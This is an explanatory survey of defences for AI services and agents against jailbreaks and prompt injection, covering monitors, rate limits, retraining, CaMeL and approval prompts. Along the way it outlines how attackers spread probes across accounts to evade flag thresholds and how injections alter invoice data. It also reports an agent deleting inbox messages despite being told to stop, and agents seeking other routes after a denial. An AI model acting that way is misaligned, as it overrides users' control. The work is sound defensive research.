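An attacker who works through controls one layer at a time learns something from every block, but each block can also leave a record with the provider. A student might ask one flagged question about a restricted chemical, but probably wouldn't send forty in an afternoon, each a slight rewording of the last. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats close similarity among rejected prompts as a strong sign that someone is refining a jailbreak. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated search had defeated leading safety classifiers but had raised many flags in the process.

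### Counting flags by account

Suppose a service has a million harmless accounts that each send 200 requests a week. Its screen wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless requests and catches only 5 per cent of an attacker's probes. The provider sets an alarm for any account that collects five flags in a week.

If false flags fall at random, only about two of the million harmless accounts will reach five flags in a given week. An attacker who sends 1,000 probes from one account will collect about 50 flags, so the alarm is practically certain to go off even though the screen missed 95 per cent of the probes.

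False flags, however, cluster on certain accounts. A toxicologist or a security teacher will trigger the same screen week after week. If 1,000 of the harmless accounts belong to such people, and the screen flags 3 per cent of their requests, about 720 of those accounts will set off the alarm in the same week. Nearly every alarm would then be false, so it is better to have someone review the account than to close it automatically.

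The alarm also weakens quickly when the attacker spreads the 1,000 probes over several accounts.

| Accounts used | Probes per account | Average flags per account | Chance that at least one account sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 12% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

Lowering the alarm threshold to two flags would catch about nine of the 100 accounts in the last row, but also about 17,500 harmless ones every week. An attacker with a single account could also slow down to 20 probes a week, but the campaign would then take almost a year, which helps the defender.

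Well-funded attackers can obtain large numbers of accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network's customers wanted to copy Claude's abilities, but the same accounts could also be used to jailbreak it.

### Linking related requests

A provider can look for attacks spread across several accounts instead of judging each account separately. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into an embedding and clusters it with similar requests from other accounts. When a cluster has gathered enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they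 belong to one attack. About 99 per cent of traffic never reaches that last step, so most users notice no delay.

The researchers split each simulated cyberattack across many accounts and hid it in harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
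|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked requests | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked requests | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is modest, and the false alarm rate of 1.47 per cent is high. A service with a million harmless conversations would interrupt 14,700 of them. On a large public service, far fewer than one in a hundred conversations are likely to be hostile, and Brown and colleagues found that their advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

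Their red-teaming was more encouraging. Six people with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text after switching accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) adds that creating and rotating accounts may look unusual to a platform.

In an indirect injection, the flagged account belongs to the victim, so the monitor has to count flags for each sender, website or tool that supplied the text.

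### Rate limits, bans and bounties

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account may send in a given time. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of a breach. A cap of 50 a day spreads those attempts over two weeks, during which the provider may notice the flags. An attacker with 100 accounts needs just over three hours. A low cap also hinders legitimate heavy users, so a provider may prefer to tighten it only after an account has collected flags.

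The same idea works on an agent that keeps trying to get around a block. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, goes back to asking the user for approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Bans remove accounts that review has confirmed as hostile. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* recounts how bans helped Anthropic disrupt an espionage campaign whose operators had divided their work into requests that each looked plausible. But a determined group replaces the accounts and adapts quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign to copy Claude, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours, according to the company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

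A bug bounty gives people who find a weakness a reason to report it instead of using it, and their reports give the developer examples to work from. The developer then has to fix the weakness quickly. In Anthropic's 2025 public contest, participants beat unchanged classifiers in only a week.

### Does retraining on more attacks help?

Developers commonly collect attacks that worked and retrain the model or classifier on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection gives better protection. It used two programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Each program attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked.

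They then retrained the models on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learned to repeat the actions it had taken on the same task when nobody attacked it. In reward training, it attempted the task and earned a reward only if it finished the user's job without carrying out the attacker's. The final test used 40 AgentDojo cases and three attacks that were not used in training. One was a fixed text, and the other two were searches of about 250 attempts per case. The table gives the per-case success rate of whichever of the three attacks did best. The last column comes from a third attack program, which the researchers built themselves.

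| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen, PISmith broke into 68.75 per cent of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke into 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. Yet with reward training, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, puts the difference at 19 hijacked cases out of 40 against 11. He also notes that the team picked the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the hijack rates describe known weak spots.

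The larger collection gave worse results in three of the four set-ups, but apart from that one comparison the differences were only one or two cases out of 40. The two collections were also almost the same size on Llama. The study is therefore good evidence that retraining on more attacks does not always help, but only weak evidence that it does harm. It compares retrained agents with each other, so it does not show that retraining left an agent weaker than before.

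He and colleagues suspect that many of the injections were repeats. An attack program that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, gets as much reward for reusing it as for finding a new one. RL-Hammer and PISmith both try to encourage variety, but their measures depend on wording, so a program can satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

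To measure variety of technique, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained attacks from outside the collection. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped rising early on. PIPETTE's program reached about 0.60 because its reward includes a bonus for novelty:

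bonus = *s* · (1 − *E*)

Here *s* is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and *E* measures how fully known techniques explain it. A reworded version of a known technique earns almost nothing. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen. It produced the most resistant agents in every row of the table, so a large collection does no harm when its contents vary.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Nobody has checked the model's ratings against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause. They found something similar in the earlier study that produced RETA. After five rounds of attack and retraining without a reward for variety, the success rate of an unfamiliar attack had risen from 20 to 25 per cent. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports evidence against the explanation. Training on three styles of injection lowered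 the attack success rate from 37.2 to 26.9 per cent, and training on all six lowered it only slightly further, to 25.5 per cent. However, people had written those six styles in advance, so even three of them may have differed from each other more than thousands of machine-made rewordings do.

Retraining can also make an agent less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, Llama completed 15 or 16 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary jobs, down from 39. Part of the retrained agent's low attack success rate may come from giving up whenever a document looks suspicious. PIPETTE's full training method also teaches the agent to check that each tool call serves the user's request, and scores individual words of the agent's output as well as the whole run. With this method, Llama completed 40 jobs, and Qwen completed 63, up from 60 before training. Adaptive searches with a small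 model as the attacker still succeeded in up to 10 per cent of cases on the three models tested this way, and a stronger attacker would probably do better.

### When protection changes without an attacker

Developers can weaken a control without changing it when they replace a model, rewrite a prompt template (the fixed text around each request) or connect a new source of documents. A probe depends on the activations of one model, so a new model needs a new probe. Waibl and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 judged prompts more accurately with a short policy and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a longer one, so an operator who swaps one judge for the other and keeps the old policy may lose accuracy. A rewritten template might put the user's task before the document, although Chen and colleagues got better protection from a reminder after the document. If a company connects its assistant to a supplier portal,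 people outside the company can write text that the assistant reads.

Regression testing means replaying a stored set of cases after every change and comparing the results with the previous version's. The set should include harmless jobs as well as attacks, since a test of attacks alone would miss Llama's fall from 39 completed jobs to 15. It also needs to be large. If the catch rate falls from 95 to 92 per cent, a set of 100 attacks will show three more misses, which may only reflect the choice of stored attacks. A set of 1,000 will show 30 more, which is probably a real loss.

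An operator who rents a model should also run the test on a schedule, because the provider may change the model or its filters without notice. The test cannot reveal weakness to an attack that nobody has stored. It also becomes less useful as models improve, because if every stored attack fails on the old version, the same attacks are unlikely to show that the new version is slightly weaker.

### Permissions that the model cannot change

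All the measures so far only delay the loss of protection. David C advises limiting the damage, since prevention may never be complete. That requires rules outside the model that hold even after it has been fooled. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was just more input to the model. A rule in the mail software that blocked deletions would have worked whatever the model did.

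The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. The assistant that records invoices needs to read one folder and write to one table. If its account cannot send email, the planted request for copies of recent invoices fails, however convincing it is. Likewise, a password that never enters the prompt cannot leak from it, so no output filter is needed to catch it. Limiting access is less convenient, because a user who wants to forward an invoice must do it by hand or grant the assistant more access.

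Some actions should be allowed only in some cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate for these. Code first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether it can be undone. For example, an agent may move a file to another folder freely, but a bank transfer should wait for approval.

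A fixed rule is only as reliable as the labels it uses. Yan built a gate that applies rules such as "ask before spending money" to any tool, with a language model deciding which tools spend money. On 100 previously unseen tools, the model's main label matched the human consensus 90 per cent of the time, and its full set of labels matched 69 per cent of the time. If the model confidently labels a payment tool as harmless, the spending rule never applies to that tool. The gate is therefore still probabilistic, and a company that needs a guarantee has to label its dangerous tools by hand.

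Few products offer much of this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared research proposals with five commercial agents and found that the products mostly ask the user or have a language model review actions in the user's place.

### CaMeL

Least privilege does little when the task requires a dangerous tool. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this by separating planning from reading untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to record a new invoice and email a confirmation to the bookkeeper.

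1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and due date, records them and emails the bookkeeper.
2. Ordinary code runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores it in a variable, so the planning model never reads it.
3. When the program needs the amount and date, a quarantined model reads the invoice and returns them. This model has no tools.
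4. The code keeps a label on each value that records where it came from. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. For instance, an email may go only to an address that the user supplied.

The planted request for copies of old invoices can fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot send anything, and the program has no step that collects old invoices. To get them, the attacker would have to change the program, which was complete before the invoice arrived.

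In the *PIPETTE* study, He and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with two small models. The attack figures are averages over five static attacks.

| | Qwen3-4B alone | Qwen3-4B with CaMeL | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Llama-3.1-8B with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate per case | 33.3% | 1.7% | 13.5% | 1.3% |
| Jobs completed, no attack | 61.9% | 57.7% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Jobs completed under attack | 44.5% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% |

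Without an attack, Qwen completed four fewer of the 97 jobs with CaMeL, and Llama completed one more. The loss was larger under attack, at five to seven percentage points. PIPETTE's training did better than CaMeL on every measure here except Llama's completed jobs without an attack, where the two tied. But the researchers did not run their adaptive searches against CaMeL, and a plan fixed in advance should help most against those attacks.

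CaMeL suits only jobs whose steps the planner can foresee. If the user says "do whatever this email asks", the plan depends on the email. The planner must also know the format of each tool's output before it has seen any. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo omit these formats, so someone has to add them once for each set of tools. People also have to write the policies. CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, because it trusts the user's request.

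False data is a more serious gap. An attacker who changes the bank details on an invoice does not need to alter the plan, because the plan is already to pay the account on the invoice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks of this kind succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time with no defence. With CaMeL's two models but no policies, the rate was 25.0 per cent, because planted text could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong value. Switching the policies on lowered the rate only to 23.1 per cent. The software lost the labels whenever the quarantined model extracted a value, so the policy check treated untrusted data as trusted. A programmer can fix that fault, but it shows that the software needs testing even when its design offers a theoretical guarantee.

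### Does human approval help?

The remaining safeguard for an irreversible action is to ask the user to approve it. This has a great advantage over adding another classifier, because the user knows what they wanted and an attacker cannot try thousands of variations on them without being noticed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users accept 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more direct test by Anthropic, as reported by Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the auto mode classifier stopped 89 per cent. Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

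The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline reflects approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading. But fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because even fresh testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands. Many prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effect.

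Clearer approval prompts seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's stated rules. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent asks to send a file it has filled with raw invoice rows. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in an ordinary approval prompt looks wrong.

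| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The gain over the short description is large, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Each decision took about twice as long, and reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half of the requests they reviewed were bad, and someone who sees one bad request in a thousand will probably be less alert.

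In Yan's study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Rules set in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than a prompt for every action. Most people had set their rules to "ask", and users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Prompting for every action also did slightly better than automatic review, unlike in Anthropic's test. This may be because Yan's prompts described everyday consequences, such as spending or deleting, and there were at most 18 of them.

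Both results favour asking users for permission rarely and clearly. A sandbox, an isolated space in which commands cannot reach other files or the network, lets code approve harmless work without asking the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84 per cent fewer permission prompts in Claude Code with sandboxing. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, because each new capability needs its own settings.

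A classifier is a reasonable safeguard for actions that someone can undo. In Anthropic's test, the classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, which is tolerable for edits to a file with a backup but not for deleting the backup. Refusing a single command may not be enough, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route after a denial. The storage system's own permissions therefore have to block every route to deleting the backup, so that neither the agent nor a tired user can override the block.
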